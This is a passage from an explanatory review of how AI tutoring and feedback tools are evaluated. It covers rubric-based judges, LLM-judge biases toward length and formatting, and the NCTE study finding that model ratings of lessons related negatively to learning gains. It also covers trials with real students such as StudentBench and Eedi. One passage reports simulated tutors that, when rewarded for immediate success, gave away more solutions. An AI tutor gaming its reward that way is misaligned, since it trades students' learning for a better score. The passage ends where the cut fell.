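Qian and colleagues then used the trained reviewer to compare ten models on 2,000 comments. Content scores ranged from 91 to more than 99 out of 100, which leaves little room to tell good models apart. The models differed most clearly in false statements, which the reviewer flagged in about a fifth of the comments by GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the test, but in only 0.5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Because the reviewer is weak at catching such errors, the true rates could be quite different.

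The score for educational effectiveness depends on weights that Qian and colleagues chose based on research on feedback. Advice on next steps, on method and on self-monitoring each has a weight of 0.4, comments on the task itself have a weight of 0.2, and praise for the person has a weight of 0. A comment that corrects the work, suggests a next step and explains a better method scores (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 1.4, or 71%. It must also include advice on self-monitoring to reach 100%, even if the student only made a typing error.

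Qian and colleagues tried equal weights and found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, scored lower. Their argument that this supports their own weights is circular, because it assumes that reasoning models give better feedback. No student received the comments, so the study can't show which weights are right.

Other groups are building similar measures. Learning Commons, the name the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (2025) gave its education work, has evaluators for how well the wording of feedback supports motivation and a growth mindset, according to its *Current and planned evaluators*. Leanlab Education's *Evaluating AI Feedback in Writing Instruction* describes a project with the writing platform Quill to compare AI feedback on students' sentences with feedback from experienced teachers. Teachers are a sensible comparison, but a match would show only that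 the AI feedback resembles theirs. In OpRaise's focus groups, staff and students had trouble telling human and AI feedback apart when the two were the same length, and they disagreed about which was better.

### Does the student's work improve?

Researchers can also give the feedback to students and see what they do with it, without having to decide in advance what good feedback looks like. Walker and colleagues review several such trials in their November 2026 update.

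In a trial by Lu and colleagues (2026), some teaching assistants at an American university received AI suggestions while they graded. They wrote nearly twice as much feedback in the same time, and the feedback was better and covered more of the grading criteria. Their students' revised work scored higher, but the students did not do significantly better on a later test.

A benchmark that scored only the comments or only the revisions would have favoured the AI suggestions. A student can improve a draft by following a comment such as "define this term in your first paragraph" without learning when a term needs defining. Revision therefore resembles practice with a chatbot, because help is still available while the student works. The later test is the result that matters for a course, although it doesn't prove that the feedback taught nothing, since a single trial can easily miss a small effect.

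Meyer and colleagues (2026) compared AI feedback with teachers' feedback on writing in German secondary schools. They found no statistically significant difference in either the revisions or the students' next piece of writing. The next piece is the better measure because students write it without comments in front of them. Students found the AI feedback more useful, clearer and more motivating, so a survey alone would have suggested an advantage that did not appear in their writing. Comparing two sources of feedback cannot show whether either one helped, or by how much, without a third group that gets no feedback.

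The effect of a comment can also depend on when it arrives, which a reviewer can't judge from the text. Delaying the feedback made no difference to students' writing in Meyer and colleagues' trial, but a delay improved the quality of American adults' code in a trial by Morris and Maes (2026).

Trials like these are cheaper than trials of tutors, because a revision may take an hour and the researchers already have the first draft for comparison. A developer could use a rubric to reject comments that are false or rude, then run a small trial on the rest. To validate the rubric, researchers would have to check whether students who received higher-scoring comments wrote better the next time.

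### Checking the reading level of generated texts

Reading level is one of the easier properties of teaching material to check. Older formulas such as Flesch-Kincaid estimate it from word and sentence length. Learning Commons has eight evaluators. Seven cover aspects of difficulty such as vocabulary, organisation and assumed background knowledge, and the eighth judges whether a text suits a grade overall. Each uses a language model to apply a rubric from Student Achievement Partners, an American education non-profit.

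In an example from Learning Commons, a product generates a science passage for fourth-graders. The evaluators rate the passage's sentences and organisation as moderately complex, as the developer intended, but they rate its vocabulary as very complex and identify the words responsible. The developer can then change the instructions and generate the passage again.

The sentence-structure evaluator sorts texts into four levels, from "slightly complex" to "exceedingly complex". Learning Commons calibrated it in stages:

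1. Eight literacy and curriculum experts rated about 80 passages from CLEAR, a public collection of reading texts. At least two experts read each passage, and a third rated it if they disagreed.
2. Three teachers rated each of about 400 more passages. The 21 teachers had first passed a test, and some of their passages were ones that the experts had already rated, as a check on their accuracy.
3. A statistical method called Dawid-Skene combined the teachers' ratings by estimating how reliable each teacher was.
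4. Learning Commons measured more than 30 features of the sentences, found which ones best predicted the ratings, and set thresholds for them.
5. It then tried more than 150 combinations of prompts, models and settings.

According to Learning Commons' *Sentence Structure*, a text is slightly complex for third grade if it meets at least two of three conditions: more than 60% of its sentences are simple, they average fewer than 12 words, and fewer than 25% contain a subordinate clause. For example, the passage "Bees live in a hive. They make honey. When a bee finds flowers, it does a dance. Other bees watch the dance." meets the first two conditions because three of its four sentences (75%) are simple and the average length is 5.5 words. If the third sentence said that the bee eats the flowers, it would be false, but the passage's rating would stay the same.

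Learning Commons kept 40% of the rated texts for the final test. On these, the evaluator gave the same level as the human raters 54% of the time, compared with 42% for a simple prompt using the same model. Both were within one level 94% of the time, but with only four levels, a program that always answered "very complex" would be within one level on three quarters of a balanced set. The evaluator's advantage over the simple prompt was largest on the hardest texts. Of the 35 that people had rated exceedingly complex, the evaluator identified 15 and the simple prompt 3.

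Learning Commons reports 70 correct answers on 86 texts for overall grade level, or 81%, which has a margin of error of about eight points. It says validation is unfinished and warns against using the evaluators for grading or placement without human review. The sentence-structure evaluator still runs on GPT-4o, an old model, because Learning Commons built it with that model and expects others to give different results, so changing the model would require new testing.

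### What happens when a company aims for the measure

In *How we evaluate and improve grade-level alignment in MagicSchool* (Rohlfs and O'Keefe, 2026), MagicSchool, a company that sells AI tools to schools, describes an outside test of one of its tools. The testers had the tool write 100 informational texts for third-graders and rated them with a Learning Commons rubric. Only 66% of the texts were at the right level. The share was 87% in social studies and 35% in science.

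The company repeated the test with nine of its tools and about 12,000 evaluations. Rohlfs and O'Keefe accept that the outside result was broadly right, but report that other student-facing tools produced texts at the right level 70% to 100% of the time. They also report that texts that were too hard were usually only one grade band above the target. The figures come from a vendor testing its own products, but they do confirm the weakness in science. The shared rubric allowed an outsider to find a fault and the company to respond in the same terms.

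MagicSchool then told its models to keep to 12 to 15 words per sentence for grades 3 to 5, with fewer long words. These instructions closely resemble the evaluator's thresholds, so scores should rise even if students don't understand the texts any better. Splitting "The ice melted because the sun warmed it" into two sentences makes each one shorter but removes "because", which links the melting to its cause. In science, the hard words are often what the lesson is meant to teach, so a text about photosynthesis that avoids the term might get a better rating and teach less. Researchers could check this by giving students both versions of a text and testing what they understood.

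Software can check alignment with the curriculum in a similar way, and Learning Commons also has evaluators for that. But checking one item at a time can miss gaps, because the questions on a worksheet can each match a standard and together still leave out much of what students need to practise, as with the science questions in Schroeder and colleagues' benchmark.

### EduBench

*EduBench* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) is meant to cover nearly everything a model might do in a school. Its nine scenarios include grading assignments, correcting errors, writing questions, producing teaching material and offering emotional support. Responses are scored on whichever of twelve measures are relevant to the scenario. These cover how well a response fits the situation, its accuracy, and teaching qualities such as clarity and encouragement.

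GPT-4o wrote the requests in the dataset, which has 18,821 items. To check automatic scoring, Xu and colleagues selected 198 items, with 11 in English and 11 in Chinese for each scenario. One human annotator and four language models scored five models' responses to these items on a 10-point scale.

The language models used as judges gave scores about one point higher than the annotator did. For teaching material, DeepSeek V3, the judge that Xu and colleagues preferred, scored all five models between 9.21 and 9.45, while the annotator scored them between 7.56 and 8.86. DeepSeek V3 ranked its own material second, but the annotator ranked it last.

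Xu and colleagues measure agreement with Kendall's W. They report 0.63 between DeepSeek V3 and the annotator and describe values around 0.6 as strong consistency. But for two raters, W is 0 when their rankings are opposite and 0.5 when they are unrelated, so 0.63 corresponds to a rank correlation of 2 × 0.63 − 1 = 0.26, which is weak. Because there was only one annotator, we can't tell whether another person would have agreed with the annotator any better.

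EduBench is useful as a list of tasks that a school might give a model, including emotional support and study plans, which few other benchmarks cover. Its scores are much less useful as evidence. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they used one annotator and made-up requests, and that no teacher has tried the methods in a real classroom.

### Usefulness in class

A worksheet's value depends partly on how the teacher adapts it to a particular class. Walker and colleagues review two trials of teachers using AI tools in their own work. In England, Roy and colleagues (2024) found that AI shortened teachers' preparation time with no detectable loss in the quality of their lesson plans. This is good evidence that the tool saved teachers time, but it doesn't show what the students learned.

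Sungu and colleagues (2026) measured effects on students after giving secondary teachers in Türkiye an AI tool that could help with many teaching tasks. The teachers used it mainly to generate material, which they accepted with little revision. Their students became less motivated and confident. Test scores did not change significantly overall, but they fell among the students of teachers whose earlier performance was below the median.

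Nobody had told the students that their teachers were using AI, so the result wasn't a reaction to knowing this. Sungu and colleagues suggest that the teachers were delegating part of their teaching to the tool. If so, a weaker teacher may be less able to spot what is wrong with a worksheet, or less inclined to adapt it. The trial did not isolate the cause, and poor material could have produced the same result. To separate these explanations, researchers could give two groups of teachers the same generated material and require one group to revise it before the lesson. Evaluating the generated worksheet alone would not detect any difference between the groups.

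## Do automatic judges reward the teaching that produces learning?

Benchmarks of replies, conversations and feedback produce far more text than experts can read, so most of them rely on an LLM judge. Without one, people would have to apply TutorBench's 1,490 rubrics again for every new model. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports that an automatic comparison of two answers costs $0.001 to $0.015, depending on the model, or $10 to $150 for 10,000 comparisons.

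LLM judges are also consistent. When Liu and colleagues had four models score the same samples ten times for ELMES+, the variance was usually about 0.01 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.11 to 0.45 for their 11 human experts. But OpRaise found that consistent scores can still be wrong in essay marking.

### Checking a judge against people

Benchmark builders usually check an automatic judge against human scores on a sample, then use the judge alone. TutorBench's judge passed this check, agreeing with experts slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other. A judge's performance depends on what it has to assess.

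In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), eight people with an average of 35 months of maths tutoring experience scored the same replies as a model. The human and model scores correlated at 0.87 for how caring a reply was but only 0.62 for how useful it was, which is closer to what a school wants to know.

Judges also seem to do better with specific criteria than with general impressions. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini as a judge of practice sessions for the practical exams in which trainee doctors interview patients. On the exam's checklist, its agreement with human examiners was 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 0.85 at stations where the trainee only had to talk to a patient. On naturalness, fluency and coherence, the human raters hardly agreed with each other, so there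 was no reliable standard for the judge.

Even with a specific criterion, an automatic judge can err by giving credit for the form of a teaching move. In a chemistry conversation from *EduFair-Bench* (2026), the tutor asked why a fluid is called supercritical, then gave the reason in its next sentence. The judge credited the tutor with scaffolding and with giving the student something to do. The human rater gave no credit for either because the tutor left the student nothing to work out.

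Some builders instead compare judges with each other, which is cheaper but can't show that any of them is right. The developers of an AI dental hygiene coach acknowledge this in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) and plan to bring in an expert. But experts don't always agree. In *PATS* (2026), a study of tutors that adapt to a student's personality, educators recruited online compared 200 conversations and agreed little with each other (kappa below 0.2). The LLM judges agreed with each other more (kappa 0.35 to 0.41).

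Even when a judge agrees well with people, it can be unclear what its score means. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) had five small models tutor a simulated student with a maths misconception for five turns, then had the student try a new problem. It scored the same 2,250 conversations in three ways. The student succeeded in 42.1% of conversations when a program looked for the exact answer, 45.8% when a program extracted numbers and allowed for rounding, and 81.3% when an LLM judge also accepted paraphrases and evidence of sound reasoning.

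Judges from three companies gave similar results, and their kappa with the human consensus was between 0.74 and 0.91 on conversations that people had also labelled. The judge was therefore sound by the usual standard. But an exam that marks only final answers would fail many of the students the judge passed. The scoring rule had nearly doubled the result, which a reader who saw only the 81.3% would not know.

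Lee and colleagues also gave some tutors a deliberately wrong diagnosis of the student's misconception, and the scores barely changed. They conclude that the tutors made little use of the diagnosis. The simulated student, GPT-5 mini, may also have solved the problem with knowledge it already had. GPT-5 mini was the main judge too. Adak and colleagues list this kind of circularity among the hazards of simulation, but judge models from other companies agreed with it, which makes favouritism unlikely.

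### Length, order and style

Soumik measured biases with pairs of answers that should have tied, such as the same content with and without formatting. The bias score is

b = (share of pairs where the judge picks the answer with the feature) − (share where it picks the other)

A score of 0 means no bias. If a judge never declares a tie, a score of 0.76 means it picks the answer with the feature 88% of the time. The table shows the scores for formatting, such as headings and bullet points, and for extra length.

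| Judge | Formatting | Extra length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting mattered most. On 30 of the pairs, two people preferred the formatted answer 57% of the time, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Newer models have replaced all five judges, so the exact figures are out of date. TutorBench uses Claude Sonnet 4 as its judge, but formatting probably matters less there because the judge checks one criterion at a time instead of choosing between two answers.

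Judges are sometimes right to prefer the longer answer. When Soumik cut answers short so that the longer one was more complete, every judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. People may also favour length. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), which compared feedback from teaching assistants with an LLM's, longer feedback tended to get higher human ratings (r = 0.50), although with so few sources of feedback this could be chance. In tutoring, a bias towards length could do real damage. "How many fourths make a half?" may be a better reply than three formatted paragraphs on common denominators, but a judge that favours length and layout would push developers towards the paragraphs.

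The order in which a judge reads two answers used to affect its verdict considerably, but Soumik found an order bias of at most 0.04 in all five models. The bias may persist in judges that also read images, which judges of photographed homework must do. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that order affected some of these judges much more than others, and that length affected them even more than order did. The usual remedy, which PATS adopted, is to run each comparison in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie.

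Preference for a model's own answers is harder to measure, since a model may rate its own answer higher because the answer is better (*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, 2026). Soumik found no consistent preference for the judge's own family of models. Liu and colleagues describe a clearer case, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro misread a problem while tutoring. Other LLM judges marked it down heavily, but Gemini gave its own tutoring 4.01 out of 5, slightly above the human experts' average.

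Developers can reduce some of these biases. Soumik combined a rubric, step-by-step reasoning and reversed order, which raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points. The highest agreement, 71%, came from the much cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Liu and colleagues made several adjustments, including showing their judges examples that experts had scored, and cut the gap between the judges' average scores and the experts' by about 30%. These methods bring a judge closer to people's opinions, which helps identify good teaching only if those opinions track what students learn.

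### Judges, experts and learning gains

Hardy and Kim tested this on the NCTE data, the public dataset that links real maths lessons to expert ratings and students' later gains. It covers about 350 fourth- and fifth-grade teachers in four American school districts over three years.

The experts watched videos and scored them with two observation instruments. Mathematical Quality of Instruction (MQI) has 13 items, such as how well the teacher explains a method, scored from 1 to 3 every seven and a half minutes. The Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS) has 12 items on teaching in general, such as behaviour management, scored from 1 to 7 every 15 minutes.

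Hardy and Kim used transcripts and prompts that Wang and Demszky (2023) had prepared for *Is ChatGPT a Good Teacher Coach?* The models read part of a lesson and rated one item at a time. There were seven rating tasks:

- From MQI: the teacher's explanations, remediation of student errors, students' questions and reasoning, and precision of mathematical language.
- From CLASS: behaviour management, instructional dialogue, and positive climate.

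For remediation, for example, a high score means the teacher addressed the cause of a misunderstanding instead of just correcting the procedure. A teacher who shows why fourths and halves are pieces of different sizes should score higher than one who only says "find a common denominator". Sixteen models, including Google's LearnLM, rated the lessons under three prompts: a plain one, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one that described the rating scale in more detail. This produced about 103,000 ratings.

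To measure learning, Hardy and Kim used value-added scores, which estimate how much a teacher contributes to students' progress over a school year. A statistical model predicts each student's end-of-year result from earlier results, background and classmates. The teacher's score is then

value-added = average of (actual score − predicted score)

If a class is expected to average 50 points and averages 53, the teacher's value-added is 3 points, or 0.2 SD if the standard deviation is 15. The NCTE study calculated one value-added score from the state test and another from its own test, and Hardy and Kim used both.

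### Kendall's tau

A judge might give every lesson a 6 where experts give a 4 and still put the lessons in the right order. Hardy and Kim therefore compared rankings, using Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of lessons and checks whether two sets of scores put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

It runs from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), and a value near 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Here is an invented example with four lessons.

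| Lesson | Model's rating | Experts' rating | Teacher's value-added (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | −0.10 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 0.15 |
| C | 4 | 3 | −0.02 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 0.05 |

Four lessons form six pairs. The model and the experts disagree only about the order of A and B, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The model and the value-added scores agree only in ranking B above C and D, so τ = (2 − 4)/6 = −0.33. The experts agree with the value-added scores on those two pairs and also in ranking B above A, so their τ with value-added is (3 − 3)/6 = 0. In this example, the model agrees well with the experts but tends to rank the lessons of less effective teachers higher.

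Real ratings include many ties, especially on a three-point scale. Hardy and Kim's version counts a tied pair as neither agreement nor disagreement and adjusts the denominator to match.

### What Hardy and Kim found

The models' ratings agreed more with each other than with the experts' ratings. The models' ratings on different items were also more closely correlated than the experts' were, so a lesson that a model rated highly for behaviour management was likely to be rated highly for instructional dialogue too. Hardy and Kim infer that the models apply the same general standard of good teaching to every item, while trained observers distinguish between the items.

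Models that agreed more closely with the experts did not agree more closely with value-added scores, and often their relationship with those scores was more negative. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better. DeepSeek-R1, for example, did not improve on DeepSeek-V3.1, which shares its base. The ratings from some smaller or older models matched learning gains slightly better, but Hardy and Kim's reading of the transcripts suggests that these models often ignored the rubric and responded to surface features that happened to correlate with higher gains.

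Combining models is a common way to improve a judge, because independent errors should cancel out. Hardy and Kim tried giving more weight to models with higher scores on tests such as the Pedagogy Benchmark, and keeping only ratings on which three models agreed. Both methods often made the results worse. For remediation of errors, weighting moved the median τ with value-added from about −0.15 to −0.28. Without ties, a τ of −0.28 would mean putting the more effective teacher's lesson first in only 36% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Both τ values are further from zero than the raw ones because Hardy and Kim scaled them up to allow for noise in the value-added scores.

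Combining the models' judgments made the results worse, probably because the models judge teaching by similar standards. Combining judgments, like averaging essay marks, removes random error but leaves shared error, which here is slightly negatively correlated with learning gains. A panel of judges, which many benchmarks treat as a safeguard, can therefore do worse than a single model.

### How much depends on the model and the prompt?

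A developer whose judge performs badly will probably try another model or rewrite the prompt. To estimate how much either change could help, Hardy and Kim put the ratings and the teachers' value-added on a common scale and used the squared difference between them as each rating's error. They then used a variance decomposition to estimate how much of the variation in these errors comes from each factor and each combination of factors.

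If one model had larger errors than the others on every lesson, the variation would come from the choice of model. If it went wrong only when rating remediation in one lesson, the variation would come from the combination of model, item and lesson. The table gives the main estimates. They don't add up to 100% because they are medians and the table omits several small combinations.

| Source of variation | Share of error variation |
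|---|---|
| Model | 7% |
| Prompt | 2% |
| Item | 8% |
| Lesson segment | 2% |
| Item and segment together | 4% |
| Model, item and segment together | 19% |
| Model, prompt and segment together | 14% |
| All four together, plus random error | 24% |

Since the model accounts for only 7% and the prompt for 2%, changing either is unlikely to improve the judge across all lessons. A new prompt may fix the judge's errors on the five lessons a developer is checking and make its judgements of five others worse. The 2% is very uncertain, though, because the study had only three prompts, and plausible values range from 0% to 58%.

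The model and prompt matter, because combinations that include one or the other account for most of the variation. But their effects depend on the lesson, so a developer can't predict them.

Hardy and Kim's headline claim, that about half of the error is common to all models, also needs care. It comes from a second analysis that tracked whether each rating was too high or too low and covered all seven items, including three they had not checked for a reliable link with learning. In the table above, the parts that involve neither model nor prompt add up to only about 14%. Hardy and Kim also acknowledge that they can't fully separate shared error from measurement error.

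### How far the result reaches

Value-added scores are noisy. Hardy and Kim compare predicting them to predicting a baseball pitcher's results from one year to the next. The scores also cover a whole year, while each rating covers a few minutes of one lesson, so even an excellent judge would have a τ close to zero. But random noise would not make the relationship negative. In a further analysis that adjusted for many features of classes, schools and teachers, the models' average τ was negative on all seven items, from −0.12 for students' reasoning to −0.36 for behaviour management. One of the adjustments was for teachers' knowledge of mathematics, which probably contributes to their effectiveness, so the adjusted figures are not obviously more accurate than the simple ones.

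Expert ratings were only weakly related to the gains. On the four items in the main analysis, their τ with value-added was 0.07 for behaviour management, 0.12 for precise language, and 0.02 for both instructional dialogue and remediation. A judge that copied the experts perfectly would therefore have been nearly useless for predicting gains. It is unsurprising that closer agreement with the experts didn't help, but the negative relationship is surprising. The experts' ratings also contain errors, and *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) shows that when human labels are unreliable, standard measures can hide the poor quality of both the labels and the model ratings.

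The models had less information than the experts, because a transcript leaves out tone, faces and what students were doing while the teacher spoke. *I code or AI code* (2026), a study of AI scoring with CLASS, raises the same concern about emotional support and classroom organisation. This could explain why the models did badly on behaviour management, but transcripts do carry some information about learning. Hardy (2025), in *Measuring Teaching with LLMs*, trained smaller language models to rate lessons, and their combined scores aligned with value-added, though their scores on individual items did not. *Measuring teaching practices at scale* analysed nearly 1,000 transcripts of English lessons in the same two grades with simpler text measures, and found that interactive teaching predicted higher value-added and teacher-centred lessons predicted lower. The failure in Hardy and Kim's study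 is therefore probably due in part to using general-purpose models that had not been trained to rate lessons.

The biggest difference between this study and a tutoring benchmark is that the models judged people teaching whole classes. In a text chat, the transcript contains everything the tutor and student wrote, and a test can measure that student's learning soon afterwards. A judge might do better with this setup. It might also do worse, because LLM tutors already write in the polished, encouraging style that LLM judges tend to reward, and differences in how much they teach may be harder to see.

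Benchmark builders who show that a judge agrees with expert teachers usually assume that students learn more from the tutors those teachers prefer. The study weakens this assumption, because among the NCTE teachers, higher ratings from experts went only faintly with more student learning, and higher ratings from models did not. Nobody in the study learned from a chatbot, so it did not test whether students learn more from LLM tutors with higher scores. It also did not test whether learning lasts beyond the school year or carries over to new kinds of problem.

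This weakness matters more when developers use a judge to train a tutor, as they could with MathTutorBench's reward model. Adak and colleagues review attempts to tie the reward more closely to learning, such as predicting whether the student will get the next question right. In simulations, tutors rewarded for immediate success gave away more solutions, while stricter teaching rules reduced the number of problems students solved in the short term. A second judge may miss the problem because it can share the biases of the model that supplied the reward. Adak and colleagues therefore recommend independent checks, including tests in which a student presses the tutor for the answer, and evidence from real learners for any claim about learning.

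## What do trials with real students show?

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark that tests AI tutors in a trial with real students. Each tutor teaches people for an hour, and its score is how much they improve on an unaided test.

### An hour of tutoring for the GRE

The subject is the GRE, an exam that many American graduate schools use in admissions. It has a maths section (Quantitative) and a reading and vocabulary section (Verbal). Over two months in the summer of 2026, Northcutt and colleagues invited about 70,000 students, most of them aged 18 to 23, through the careers platform Handshake, whose AI division funded the study. The analysis covers 2,383 people and 2,469 sessions, because some people took part more than once. Each session had four steps:

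1. The student took a 27-question test of normal GRE length, either Quantitative (47 minutes) or Verbal (41 minutes).
2. The student spent about five minutes reviewing the questions they had got wrong.
3. For the next hour, depending on random assignment, the student chatted with one of 13 AI tutors, had a video call with an expert human tutor, or watched educational videos unrelated to the GRE.
4. The student took another 27-question test without help.

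Former question writers from ETS and Kaplan wrote new questions for both tests, since old GRE papers may be in the models' training data. The order of the two tests was random, so a harder second test could not hide learning. Human and AI tutors saw the student's mistakes on the first test but never saw the second. The AI tutors ran on two short prompts with little software around them, so the results apply more to the models than to finished products.

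| Comparison | Difference in gain (percentage points) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI tutor against videos, Quantitative | 6.86 | 4.02 to 9.69 (95%) |
| AI tutor against videos, Verbal | 5.47 | 2.46 to 8.47 (95%) |
| AI tutor against videos, both sections | 6.15 | 4.08 to 8.21 (95%) |
| AI tutor against human tutor, both sections | −0.58 | −2.18 to 1.03 (90%) |

An extra 6.15 points is between one and two more correct answers out of 27. Northcutt and colleagues put the human tutors' price at $75 an hour, or $4.81 for each point gained, which implies that their students gained about 15.6 points. Subtracting the extra 6.15 points implies that people who watched videos, without any tutoring, also gained roughly 9.

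### What "equivalent" means

Northcutt and colleagues used an equivalence test, because failing to find a difference between two tutors does not show that they are equally good. They set a margin of 0.25 SD of the learning gains, or 4.09 points, and tested whether the data could rule out a larger difference in either direction. The AI tutors pass because the 90% interval for the difference, −2.18 to 1.03, lies entirely within that margin. They would also pass with a margin of 0.20 SD.

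The equivalence margin of 4.09 points is generous, since it is two thirds of the AI tutors' advantage over the videos. A tutor could in principle count as equivalent to a human while adding less than half as much. The pooled result is better than that, because at the bottom of the interval the AI tutors trail the human tutors by only about a third of the human tutors' advantage over the videos. In the Verbal section alone, Northcutt and colleagues could not establish equivalence.

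The comparison with human tutors also rests on much less data than the full sample suggests. At least 2,135 sessions used an AI tutor, which leaves at most 334 for human tutoring and the videos combined. The equivalence test had only 1.59 degrees of freedom, a measure of the independent information behind an estimate. Two or three equally busy tutors would provide about that much, so other tutors might have produced a different result. Northcutt and colleagues also excluded incomplete and low-effort sessions, which could have distorted the comparison between videos and tutoring if bored people in the video group gave up more often than people with a tutor.

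### Can the design rank models at a bearable cost?

With about 164 sessions per AI tutor, *StudentBench* has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.31 SD, or 5 points, between two tutors. Adjusting for scores on the first test improves this a little. Because 5 points is nearly the whole benefit of an hour's tutoring, the study can distinguish a good tutor from a useless one but is unlikely to detect much smaller differences.

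Northcutt and colleagues report that the best AI tutor in each topic area beat the human average in five of the seven areas. A different AI tutor led in each area, as would tend to happen by chance. If all 13 AI tutors were equally good, the highest average in a section would still be about 3 points too high by chance, and the averages for single topics are noisier.

Detecting a 2-point difference between tutors would take about 1,050 sessions per tutor, or 13,650 for 13 tutors. At the $50 that Contractor and Reyes paid each participant at Middlebury, participant payments would total about $680,000. Running the models cost between 7 cents a session (Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model) and $21.24 (GPT-5.5 Pro). A foundation could afford such a study once, but few developers could repeat it for every release, even though each additional model would add only about $50,000 in payments.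 The schedule is more practical than that of a year-long school trial, since the study took two months and added new models as they came out.

The most quoted result is that Gemma 4 31B cost half a cent per point gained, 918 times less than a human tutor. It passed its own equivalence test (p = 0.044) because the margin is wide, even though its students gained about 12.9 points by the same arithmetic, 2.7 fewer than the human tutors' students. The 918-fold ratio also includes points that the video group gained too. Counting only the points gained beyond that group lowers it to roughly 670, which is still very large. Six AI tutors passed individually, but Northcutt and colleagues did not correct for running so many tests, and a tutor could fail because too few people had used it.

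*StudentBench* also collected the kind of expert judgement that other benchmarks rely on. In 2,028 comparisons, 51 expert GRE tutors chose between lesson plans and practice problems that different models had written for the same student. A program also checked the transcripts for six teaching behaviours, such as asking the student to explain. Anthropic's models did well on all three rankings, and the experts' preference was clear for most pairs of models. But some models that ranked poorly produced learning gains equivalent to those of human tutors. This fits the weak link between ratings and learning in the NCTE lessons, although the gains are too noisy to rule out a link. Northcutt and colleagues have published the data, so others can test for a link.

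Response speed may matter more than these rankings reflect. In the Quantitative sessions, students who got faster replies wrote more messages, students who wrote more solved more practice problems, and those who solved more gained more. None of these relationships was statistically significant in the Verbal sessions. Faster replies might not have caused the gains, since easy questions probably get quicker replies and students who ask them may be learning faster anyway.

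The participants were adults in a paid study, and they took the second test straight after the lesson. No group spent the hour on GRE practice problems alone, so the study can't separate the value of the tutor from that of practice.

### Supervised tutoring in five schools

Two trials on Eedi, a platform used by hundreds of UK secondary schools, tested AI tutoring in ordinary maths lessons. The first, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025), ran in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools. When pupils answered the first question of a unit incorrectly, some always received a pre-written hint about their mistake. The others entered a text chat, and each time the platform randomly connected them to a human tutor or to LearnLM.

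A human tutor read every message that LearnLM drafted and could approve, edit or replace it. Seventeen tutors did this for 3,617 messages and approved 74.4% without changes. When they later reviewed their corrections, they found five factual errors and nothing harmful. The table shows how often pupils then succeeded.

| Measure | Hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
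| Any later attempt on the same topic | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Only the last row comes close to measuring learning, because pupils answered that question before getting any help with it. LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 points there, with an interval from −1.4 to 12.4. The team calculated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better, which is encouraging but weaker than the usual standard for a finding. The same pupil could also be tutored by both LearnLM and a human during the trial, so something learned from one could raise the results credited to the other.

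The advantage of a human tutor over a hint shrinks from 26 points on the same question to 4.5 on the next topic.

The trial tested LearnLM together with expert tutors, so it can't show what the model would have done alone, but the tutors' edits give some idea. In 44.3% of the edits, the tutor changed the pace of the conversation, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had understood and wanted to move on. Many benchmarks reward a tutor for asking another guiding question, but some of these pupils had lost patience. Another 19.5% of the edits adjusted LearnLM's tone.

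### The larger trial and its registration

Eedi and Google DeepMind ran a bigger trial in 2026. Researchers often register trials in advance so that they can't decide afterwards which result to call the main one. Brazão (2026), in *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, registered this one on 9 April, four days before the tutoring began. He planned for about 1,200 pupils in Years 8 to 10 (roughly ages 12 to 15) at ten UK schools, with random assignment to four groups:

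- 225 pupils would get Eedi's standard material after a wrong answer, including explainer videos and practice questions.
- 375 would chat with a supervised AI tutor that knew the question, the pupil's answer and the likely misconception.
- 375 would chat with a supervised AI tutor that also knew the pupil's history.
- 225 would chat with a human tutor who had no AI help.

Among the 1,179 pupils in the results, those in the three tutored groups answered 56% to 58% of follow-up questions correctly, compared with 43% for pupils given standard material. But tutoring produced no gain on Star Maths, a standardised test that 916 pupils took both before and after. The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) likewise reports that the AI tutor matched human tutors in real-time help and did not improve standardised test scores.

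Eedi registered Star Maths as the primary outcome and the questions that follow a tutoring session as secondary outcomes. By that standard, the main result is that tutoring made no detectable difference. According to the registered abstract, AI tutoring "produced" the 5.5-point increase in the earlier trial, although the interval for it included zero. *Launched*, Eedi's announcement of the new trial, more cautiously calls the 2025 findings signposts.

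The announcement also differs from the registration. It mentions 1,525 pupils and 12 weeks, but the registered tutoring dates, 13 April to 21 June, span ten weeks. If 1,525 pupils did start, only 60% were included in the Star Maths comparison. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but the comparison can still be biased if pupils miss the second test for reasons connected to their group.

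### How both results can be true

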